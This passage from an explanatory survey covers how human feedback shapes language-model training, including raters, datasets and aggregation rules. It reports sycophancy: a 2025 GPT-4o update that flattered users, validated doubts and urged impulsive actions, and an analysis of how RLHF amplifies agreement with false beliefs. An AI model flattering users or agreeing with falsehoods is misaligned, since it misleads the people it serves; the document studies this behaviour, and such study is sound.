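When a user corrects a model's draft, the two versions form a ready-made preference pair, though the reason for the correction may be unclear. Someone who deletes "God bless you" from a condolence letter may be devout but writing to an atheist. Repeat use is even harder to interpret. People return to a chatbot because it helped them, because it failed and they have to ask again, or because they enjoy the company.

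Arena had a similar problem with a leaderboard it launched in June 2026, which ranks models partly on users' behaviour, including downloads and retries. One score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and a model that was right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September.

The best-documented failure of product feedback is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, and that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the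 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User ratings influenced both the training and the decision to release. During training, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In its early assessment, this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's account includes no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so it supports the claim that user ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but not that they were the sole cause.

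Before release, OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks, including automated tests, safety tests aimed mainly at malicious users, and conversations with experienced staff. Some of the staff felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. No test measured sycophancy specifically, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users over the staff's doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

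### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a mild tendency to agree into a strong one. They consider prompts where the user states or implies something false, and separate replies that agree with the user from those that correct the user.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees. An ideal reward model would score that reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(k × 0.41), where k is the strength of the optimisation and the inverse of β, the penalty strength in InstructGPT's objective. If the model originally agreed 20% of the time and the raters remain split 60–40, it will agree 27% of the time when k is 1, 65% when k is 5 and 94% when k is 10.

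Whether training amplifies agreement with a falsehood depends on the average of the log-odds, so a majority for agreement in most comparisons is not enough. Suppose ten agreeing replies are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the votes and the tenth, an absurd one, wins 1%. The heavy defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins, and the average reward slightly favours correction. Training also cannot amplify agreement in a model that never agreed with the falsehood before training.

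Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. So optimisation can make a model more honest when the reward favours correction, as it did for most of these prompts.

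Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, but they have not tested this. The conjecture is worth testing because ChatGPT's thumbs, Arena's votes and the HUMAINE comparisons all come from people rating replies to their own prompts.

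They also think their analysis supports using feedback from written rules or AI models instead of people. But Olmo 3 grew more sycophantic even without human raters, which is a reason for caution.

### What users click and what they would endorse

A click records what a user thought of a reply at the time. Suppose the grieving user writes that her brother's carelessness killed their mother, and the chatbot agrees. She may press thumbs-up that night and wish a month later that it had questioned her, but the developer receives only the thumbs-up.

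To learn the second, the developer would have to ask her again later, perhaps after she has seen the medical records. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how the company would measure that satisfaction. Counting return visits would not be enough, because people often go back to things they wish they used less.

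Developers can also go wrong by overruling users' clicks. OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about GPT-4o, but staff who have absorbed one company's guidelines could mistake an unfamiliar form of politeness for flattery. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. False beliefs about dates or arithmetic are easy to identify. But if a user writes that her mother is with God now, applying the penalty would train the model not to affirm her faith, even though she might endorse an affirming reply however long she thought about it.

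## Who gives the feedback, and what are they allowed to choose from?

The choice of raters and of candidate responses limits the result before a developer combines anyone's judgments.

### The paid rating workforce

Developers often hire raters through other companies. Surge AI, founded in San Francisco in 2020, has supplied OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 2025 it had about 110 employees but had reportedly contracted with more than a million raters. A proposed class action filed in California that May alleges that it should have treated its raters as employees. One project may use only a small part of this pool, so its size reveals little about whose tastes a particular model learned. Anthropic's public set of 169,352 English-language comparisons came from 115 raters, and 28 of them made most of the choices, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

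Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI hired people to give feedback for InstructGPT. Candidates took four tests. In the first, they flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings. In the second, they ranked outputs. OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers on both. In the third, the researchers graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts out of 7. In the fourth, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on each of the first two tests and a 6 on the third, but made the final selection subjectively.

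Tests like these remove careless people, along with some careful people who disagree with the researchers. A candidate who differed from the researchers on six of 20 rankings would fall below 75% agreement, whether because they rushed or because they held a different view. The fourth test was meant to broaden the team. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it relied on what candidates said about themselves.

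The guidelines for the final evaluations included a reminder that "football" need not mean American football. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This standard is sensible for a commercial product, but it probably favours the secular reply to the grieving user, since customer assistants seldom mention God.

OpenAI published demographic data on its raters from a voluntary, anonymous survey, which 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered. Of respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had 5% each. Those percentages fit four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each other country. About three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. The published results do not cover religion or first language.

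Even this small survey shows how the available options affect an answer. Its published ethnic categories include Southeast Asian and East Asian but not South Asian. Just over half of the respondents identified as Southeast Asian, far more than the four Filipinos could account for, so the Bangladeshis probably picked the nearest option. Ouyang and colleagues then described the team as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia.

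An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), surveyed 21 of its raters and found that they came from a range of countries but were most often white and American. It argued that as tasks become more open to disagreement, raters should include people from the groups the model will affect. InstructGPT's raters mostly spoke English, and some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't know. Even an accurate translation of a condolence message may not show whether the original would sound cold to a native speaker.

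### PRISM and the choice of panel

Developers rarely publish enough about their raters for anyone to test whether a different panel would have changed the result. The public PRISM dataset makes such a test possible. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants include samples from Britain and the United States matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. Everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole still leaned white, Western and educated.

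Each participant first completed a profile with their demographics, their experience with chatbots and, in their own words, their values and instructions for an ideal AI model. They also rated how important various qualities were to them. Participants then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something that people in their community would dispute. Up to four anonymous models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the top-rated model. By the end of 2023, PRISM contained 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a profile.

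The researchers used the participants' profiles to re-rank the models as if only some of the participants had taken part. Among participants in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places below its overall position. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because even random groups of 100 people often disagreed about which model was best.

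Ratings also depended on the subject of the conversation. The open model Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Participants marked models down for refusing to engage and, less severely, for remarks about being an AI without opinions. Developers would learn little about either behavior from a panel that never raises a divisive subject.

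Kirk and colleagues then examined who is satisfied when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew a panel at random and found the model it rated highest on average. They measured how well that model suited a wider population by its average rating and by how often people preferred it to the other models they saw in the opening round. They repeated this many times with representative panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with panels of 100 containing only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over.

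Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, all-male panels served the population worse than representative panels of the same size. Leaving a group out generally made its members less satisfied. All-white panels of 100, by contrast, served the population as a whole slightly better than representative panels did, but served people who were not white worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the all-white panel without seeing that it left the minority worse off.

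No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown beside three others, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random. These results come from selecting among finished models, so they apply more directly to deciding which version to release than to training a reward model.

### What 15,000 people chose

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, but the models wrote all the replies. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when people can choose from a wider range of replies. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population by age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched by race.

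The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and each participant saw 20 of them in a local language. Every prompt came with four short answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three by hand so that two took opposite positions on a question of values and the third was balanced.

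For about 70% of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

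Answers at the secular or self-expression end scored 1, balanced answers 0.5, and answers at the opposite end 0. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average for the answers they chose. In all five countries, most scores were near the middle but many people fell clearly towards each end, and the national patterns looked much alike. The survey is therefore better evidence that people within a country want different things from a chatbot than that preferences differ between countries such as Brazil and Italy.

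The researchers gave 21 language models the same prompts, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was more or less secular, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the chart. Replies in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The English replies matched only 41% of human preference scores.

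To get the 41%, Zhang and colleagues took the models' lowest score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method can count someone far more secular than any model as a match, but it excludes anyone just below either threshold.

The count also leaves out every time a participant chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Indians 35%, and people in the other three countries between 45% and 53%. Excluding these choices was reasonable because the default answer usually leaned secular or self-expressive, which gave that end of the scale two of the four options. But it means the 41% describes people's second-best choices as much as their first. When the researchers put the default choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values.

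The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. Removing the default choices would have left a typical American with five or six, or about three per dimension. Scores based on so few choices vary widely even among people with no firm values. If people picked at random among the three hand-selected answers, with three choices per dimension and both thresholds at 0.5, 40% would count as matched. So the survey shows that people's choices are divided, but it cannot show how much of the division comes from stable values.

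Another difficulty is that the AI judge scored models differently from how participants were scored. A participant could choose the balanced answer and score 0.5, but the judge had to classify which way a model's reply leaned and almost never recorded a tie. A model that leaned very slightly secular every time would score 1, the same as a strongly secular one. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 88–91% on the other, but these figures come from answers selected to be clearly different, which are the easiest to classify.

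The second dimension also combines different attitudes. The judge's instructions associated survival values with both economic security and low levels of trust and tolerance. Advice to save money and a remark hostile to foreigners would therefore both fall at the survival end, although many people would welcome the first and reject the second.

### Why sampled candidates hide preferences

The practical problem for training is that raters for preference datasets usually choose from a model's ordinary replies. A developer generates several replies to one prompt independently and relies on chance to make them differ. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. If one token is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is three times as likely at 2 and 81 times as likely at 0.5.

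Raising the temperature changes the wording of replies more reliably than it changes their values. For example, "Healing takes time" may become "give yourself time to heal", which doesn't help someone who wanted a prayer. Zhang and colleagues found that higher temperatures did not consistently produce a wider range of values. At a temperature of 1, averaged across models, a set of four replies included at least one traditional reply for only 15% of prompts and at least one survival-oriented reply for 30%.

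Suppose a model has a 4% chance of writing the religious reply to the grieving user on each attempt. The chance that at least one of four replies is religious is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. If 1,000 raters each see a fresh set of four, only about 150 of them will see a religious reply. If 40% of raters prefer it, about 60 will choose it, while the other 340 who prefer it can only choose among secular replies. A careful analyst could still find the 40% split in those 150 sets, but a reward model would learn mostly from the other 850.

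### Asking for different answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which generating one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They used a single instruction that asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". The model writes all four in a single output, so each reply can depend on those before it. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

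For example, when a user wrote, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", ordinary sampling from GPT-4o produced four replies that all began with "Of course!" and asked much the same question. With the new instruction, one reply suggested starting the task for five minutes, and another defended slowing down because life isn't only about productivity. A rater's choice between these two replies reveals something about her attitude to work.

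To test whether better candidate responses improve training, the researchers used PRISM's prompts to build three sets of responses: ordinary samples from one Llama model, deliberately varied responses from the same model, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always preferred a particular value, such as tradition. The researchers trained models on its choices, and GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model's replies showed more of that value than the original model's.

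An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO to favour traditional values won 49% of these contests after learning from ordinary samples, about the rate expected by chance. It won 56% with the responses from 21 models and 81% with the varied ones. Adding models helped much less than asking one model for variety. The pattern held in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, model and training method. The exception was the attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with examples in the prompt.

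Because GPT-4o supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments, its misreadings of Inglehart and Welzel matter less here than in the survey. The experiment shows that training can instill a consistent preference when the candidate responses differ on it. Human raters are less consistent, and the experiment didn't test whether people with traditional values liked the resulting models. GPT-4o may have favored a model simply because it mentioned family and religion more often.

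Variety also depends on how the model represents differences between people. If Llama's religious replies are stock phrases about faith and strength, a Hindu widow and a Pentecostal widow may both be choosing replies that imitate what would comfort someone else. Even at 60% coverage, two in five prompts have no traditional reply.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. These raters are separate from the 15,000 people surveyed. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, a rater chose among four replies. On the first turn of a conversation, three replies were deliberately varied and one was a default reply. On later turns, all four were varied.

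Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, raters were told to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. They made a median of 67 comparisons each, enough in most cases for researchers to look for consistent tastes. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same set of replies. This isn't possible with PRISM, which has one rater per prompt.

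Recruiting a balanced panel was hard, even with pay of $28 to $90 an hour. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. Only 8% of the American raters had no education beyond secondary school. All the instructions were in English, so Hindi speakers who knew no English could not take part, even to judge replies in Hindi.

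The researchers also told the model that drafted their supplied prompts to avoid politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health, among other topics. That would probably have ruled out the grieving user's message. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but a prompt written by one rater does not show how ten people disagree about the same replies.

### What each kind of question reveals

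Developers also decide the format in which raters give their answers. In the earlier example, a devout rater chooses the secular reply out of politeness, and three formats would each record her judgment differently.

| Format | What she might record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The secular reply is better | How much better, and why |
| Ratings | Secular 82, religious 78 | Why, and whether another rater's 82 means the same |
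| Written explanation | "I'd want the prayer myself, but she may not believe" | How many other raters share this reason |

Comparisons are quick and fit the standard loss function for a reward model. Ratings also show how strongly people prefer a response, and a developer can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues chose a rating slider for this reason, while accepting that it takes more effort and that people use scales differently.

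*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of methods that has not been peer-reviewed, measured how much comparisons, scores and written comments each help to recover raters' combined preference in HelpSteer3, a dataset with all three. Comparisons supplied most of the information, and scores and comments added only a little. That supports using comparisons to find out which reply is more popular. It is less useful for learning what a minority of raters prefer, because the target was the combined preference. In the same analysis, the comments did help to explain why raters disagreed.

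Asking people about their values in general does not replace asking about particular replies. Nearly all of PRISM's participants said factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were split on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and wide variation. These general ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing a model, perhaps because the conversations raised different concerns.

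Written feedback can also reveal a preference for something that no candidate reply offered. One PRISM participant complained that the model hadn't asked any questions, writing that "a conversation is a back and forth". Slider ratings could have recorded this preference only if one of the models had asked a question. In the small study before the 15,000-person survey, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe a better reply when none of the candidates suited them.

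Explanations accompany 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. They are all in English, whatever the language of the conversation, so that staff could check their quality, and the researchers removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor ones. An Italian rater who knows why a condolence sounds wrong but can't explain it in English would look careless.

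## Why do raters disagree, and how are their conflicts settled before training?

Most training methods require a single answer, so developers tend to settle raters' conflicts while preparing the data, and the rejected judgments never reach the model. How much this matters depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Mistakes, unclear prompts, tastes and values

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) separates simple errors, such as misreading the instructions or pressing the wrong button, from what it calls human label variation, which comes from real ambiguity or real differences between people. In one example the paper cites, 100 people judged whether the statement that advances in technology usually come in waves implies that advances in electronics do too. Eighty-two thought it did, 17 thought it left the matter open, and one thought it implied the opposite.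 The 17 had a reasonable point, because a general rule allows exceptions. The last person probably made an error, though the count alone doesn't prove it.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets whose prompts came mainly from real users. (This is a different team from the one behind Community Alignment.) In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as divergent if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. They found divergence in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

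The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes to them. One disagreement could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
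| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| What the model claims it can't do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. Raters saw two fair readings of that request, one response that described the server's strengths and another that displayed a command prompt.

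Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, because more than 75% involve things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. They show that such differences are common, but their evidence about how many disagreements are mistakes is weaker. None of their ten categories covers careless rating. The "errors" row covers faults in the responses, which some raters miss or forgive. If a rater clicked at random on the two necklace answers, the researchers would probably attribute the disagreement to length. They also differed among themselves about the causes. When three of them labelled the same examples, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

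Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and a person's patience for long answers may have nothing to do with upbringing, so the table gives little support to the idea that most disagreement is cultural. Differences in values are more likely to play a part in the disagreements about safety and refusals, where MultiPref's raters disagreed about questions such as whether a chatbot should explain how to physically discipline a pet.

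Some researchers deliberately look for disagreement between raters when they study safety. Aroyo and colleagues published the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) in 2023. It treats differences between raters as a signal for safety evaluation, according to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). If one group regularly finds a reply threatening and another does not, a developer can learn something from the split that a single "safe" label would hide.

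Researchers can guess in advance which sort of disagreement a task will produce. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Identifying what a blurry photograph shows usually has a right answer. Deciding whether a remark is sexist depends on people's own beliefs, so reasonable people will differ. Kraus and Kroll suggest running a small pilot and examining the disagreements. If clearer instructions make the disagreements disappear, the task probably caused them.

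### When raters would accept either reply

A comparison can also record a disagreement that doesn't exist. Two raters might be happy with either of two replies, but if the form requires each of them to choose one and they choose differently, the data will show a disagreement.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by letting people in Malaysia accept as many replies as they liked. Their opening example is the date of the country's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The example involves both an unclear prompt and a difference in perspective. A clearer question would establish which event the user means, but a person from Sabah might still object to a model that always assumes 1957.

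The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three models each replied to every prompt. Three randomly assigned participants marked each reply as acceptable or not and explained why. After filtering, the study had 20 participants, 107 prompts and 963 judgments.

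On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. On each of these prompts, a rule that keeps only one winner would discard at least one reply with majority support. For example, all three participants accepted a pragmatic reply to a question about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work. The rule would keep that reply and discard one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, which two participants also accepted.

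The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted replies. The figure therefore shows that people are often content with more than one reply, which is reason enough to question single-winner rules. It can't show that the accepted replies reflect different cultural outlooks in Malaysia. The participants' written explanations are better evidence of such differences, but Chua and colleagues present only a handful as illustrations. They also say that they can't estimate national opinion from 20 people.

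### Settling conflicts with guidelines and experts

Developers can try to prevent disagreement by writing stricter guidelines. This works well when the disagreement comes from mistakes or vague tasks, but it can go too far. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would recognise as a description of violence on television.

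Five raters might score a joke about a saint on a scale from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive), with three giving it a 1 and two giving it a 5. If a guideline told them to mark a religious joke as offensive only if it attacks believers, all five might answer 1. The dataset would then show perfect agreement, although two raters would be just as offended as before.

A developer can instead have an adjudicator review the conflicting answers and make the final decision. For a question about drug doses, a pharmacist's opinion should outweigh those of five lay raters. No comparable expert exists for the joke. A theologian could say whether it misrepresents doctrine, but she has no special expertise in whether it is offensive, and as adjudicator her opinion would still override those of the five raters.

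Raters can also discuss the item and try to agree among themselves. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on public space in Montreal, Mushkani (2026) tried this with residents who rated and ranked pictures of streets. Discussion brought their answers closer together on some criteria but did not end the disagreement. Residents agreed more about features they could see than about social qualities such as inclusivity. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding, which a vote cannot, but the more confident speakers may win.

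Finally, a developer can discard the items raters disagree on most. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them to study the disagreement. Discarding such items makes sense when they are badly written, but when people disagree about values, it removes the questions on which a developer most needs to know what different people think.

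### One joke under six rules

If the developer keeps the joke, a program has to turn its ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 into training data, and the result depends on the rule the program uses to combine them.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Average | 2.6, or 3 after rounding |
| One rater at random | 1 (60% of the time) or 5 (40%) |
| Full consensus | Nothing, because the item is discarded |
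| Soft label | 60% for 1, 40% for 5 |
| Keep every rating | Five separate entries |

Majority vote gives the same result as if all five raters had found the joke harmless. The average reflects the two who were offended, but nobody gave that score. It is close to 3, which means "neutral" on many scales, though none of the raters was neutral. A joke that mildly bothered everyone and scored 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 would have the same average of 2.6.

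A soft label keeps the proportions. To train on it, a developer replaces the single correct answer in the loss function with a weighted mixture. If p is the probability that the model assigns to "not offensive", the loss is

loss = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when p is 0.6, so the model does best by predicting the three-to-two split. Keeping every rating as a separate entry has the same effect in this simple case, because the three entries for 1 and the two for 5 contribute the same terms in the same proportions.

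A soft label from five people is only a rough estimate. If two of five randomly chosen people are offended, the share of the whole population that would be offended could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Hiring more raters narrows the range but costs money. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could make a better estimate from the same few people's answers. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with older and younger relatives at New Year. The workers answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers used answers from up to 20 of the workers to predict how the other 19 had answered.

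One method adjusted the small group's proportions slightly towards a prior expectation. The other trained a model to predict the larger distribution from the small group's answers. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, the two methods performed about equally well. With five-point answers, the trained model needed about 44% fewer people to match the first method, and with 11-point answers about 54% fewer.

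Simple proportions waste information. To estimate how many people would score the joke 2 or below, the simple method uses only the share of raters who did. It treats a 3 and a 5 the same, although a cluster of 3s suggests that many other people would give a 2. A model can learn to use that clue, but it has to be trained on questions that a larger group has already answered, and its predictions are only as representative as that group.

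Even an accurate soft label doesn't show which rater gave which answer. If raters split 60–40 on each of 100 jokes, the soft labels are identical whether the same raters were in the minority every time or the minority changed from joke to joke. The first pattern suggests a group that is consistently outvoted, and the second suggests ordinary differences in humour. Xu and colleagues therefore urge developers to publish each rater's answers. They note that HelpSteer2 at first provided only average scores and later added the individual ones.

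### How reliability weighting can silence a minority

Some methods give certain raters' votes more weight than others. The best known, Dawid–Skene, is named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody can observe directly, and that each rater reports it with stable accuracy. A program first guesses the true labels, for example by majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater matches those labels, re-estimates the labels with more weight on the raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

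Weighting raters by their estimated reliability can work better than a vote on factual questions. Two careful raters may correctly identify a rare bird in a photograph while three careless ones get it wrong, and the raters' labels on other photographs can show who is more reliable. But as Kagrecha and colleagues point out, methods for combining crowdworkers' labels generally assume that each question has a true answer and that raters report it with some error. When there is no true answer, a rater's estimated reliability largely measures how often she agrees with the other raters.

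Suppose the three raters who found the joke harmless are secular and the two who found it offensive are devout. On the many other items all five have judged, they agree about threats and insults, but the devout pair often object to religious jokes that the others don't mind. In a simple version of the method with two labels, a rater with estimated accuracy p receives a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). If the program estimates that the secular raters are 95% accurate and the devout raters 70%, each secular rater gets a weight of 2.94 and each devout rater 0.85.

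The five raters split 60–40 on the original joke, but the method combines their votes into odds of about 1,260 to 1 that it is truly inoffensive, a probability above 99.9% (assuming that both labels were equally likely at the start). Suppose only one secular rater and the two devout raters vote on the next joke. The devout raters would win a majority vote by two to one, but they lose under the weighted rule because their combined weight is 1.69 against the secular rater's 2.94.

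The full Dawid–Skene method estimates each rater's errors separately for each label. It could show that the two devout raters are accurate when they call something harmless and too quick to call things offensive. But it would still treat their view of religious jokes as a bias to correct. It also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it does not use the pair's repeated objections to the same jokes, which are the best evidence that they are not making mistakes.

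Developers can check for carelessness without comparing a rater's answers with the majority's. They can repeat an item a week later, include a few questions with undisputed answers, or plant an instruction in the text to see who is reading. Ali and colleagues planted an instruction, set a minimum completion time of five minutes, and later checked for people who gave the same rating on every question. Together, these checks removed about a quarter of their recruits.

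### Predicting each rater and choosing a jury

A developer can also postpone the decision by training a model to predict each rater's answer separately. Such a model usually has a shared part trained on everyone's data and a small part for each rater. For the joke, it would predict 1 for three raters and 5 for two. It could also predict how a particular rater would probably react to a joke she has never seen, without the developer paying her again.

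Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on such predictions. The developer specifies a jury, for example six devout people and six secular ones, and the model predicts each juror's rating and combines these ratings into a verdict. With the original mix of three secular raters and two devout ones, the joke's middle rating is 1. With three devout jurors and two secular ones, it is 5, even though nobody's opinion of the joke has changed.

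Someone must still choose the jury, just as someone recruits the raters for a majority vote, but the choice of jury is explicit and other people can challenge it. In practice, a program needs many answers from a person before it can predict her next one. With only a few, it has to rely on what people like her tend to say, which risks stereotyping her.

### What Ali and colleagues found

Ali and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that test how these choices affect trained models. They recruited 1,095 people, 563 of whom lived in the United States and 525 in Germany (the others didn't say). Each person judged five responses on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

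All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The findings are therefore more informative about offensive material than about everyday requests.

On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses. Their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, averaged over the five qualities. Any difference counted as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random among five options would differ 96% of the time.

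Raters within the same group still disagreed about toxicity. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both men and women. A developer who used only women's ratings would still have to settle most of the conflicts.

Some average differences between groups were statistically significant. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure refers to odds. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, the model would predict that about 45% of comparable men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. People in their fifties found responses less helpful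 than the youngest group did. The researchers found no significant difference between Americans and Germans on any of the five qualities, although two wealthy Western countries are a poor test of how far cultures can differ.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked whether they showed emotional awareness.

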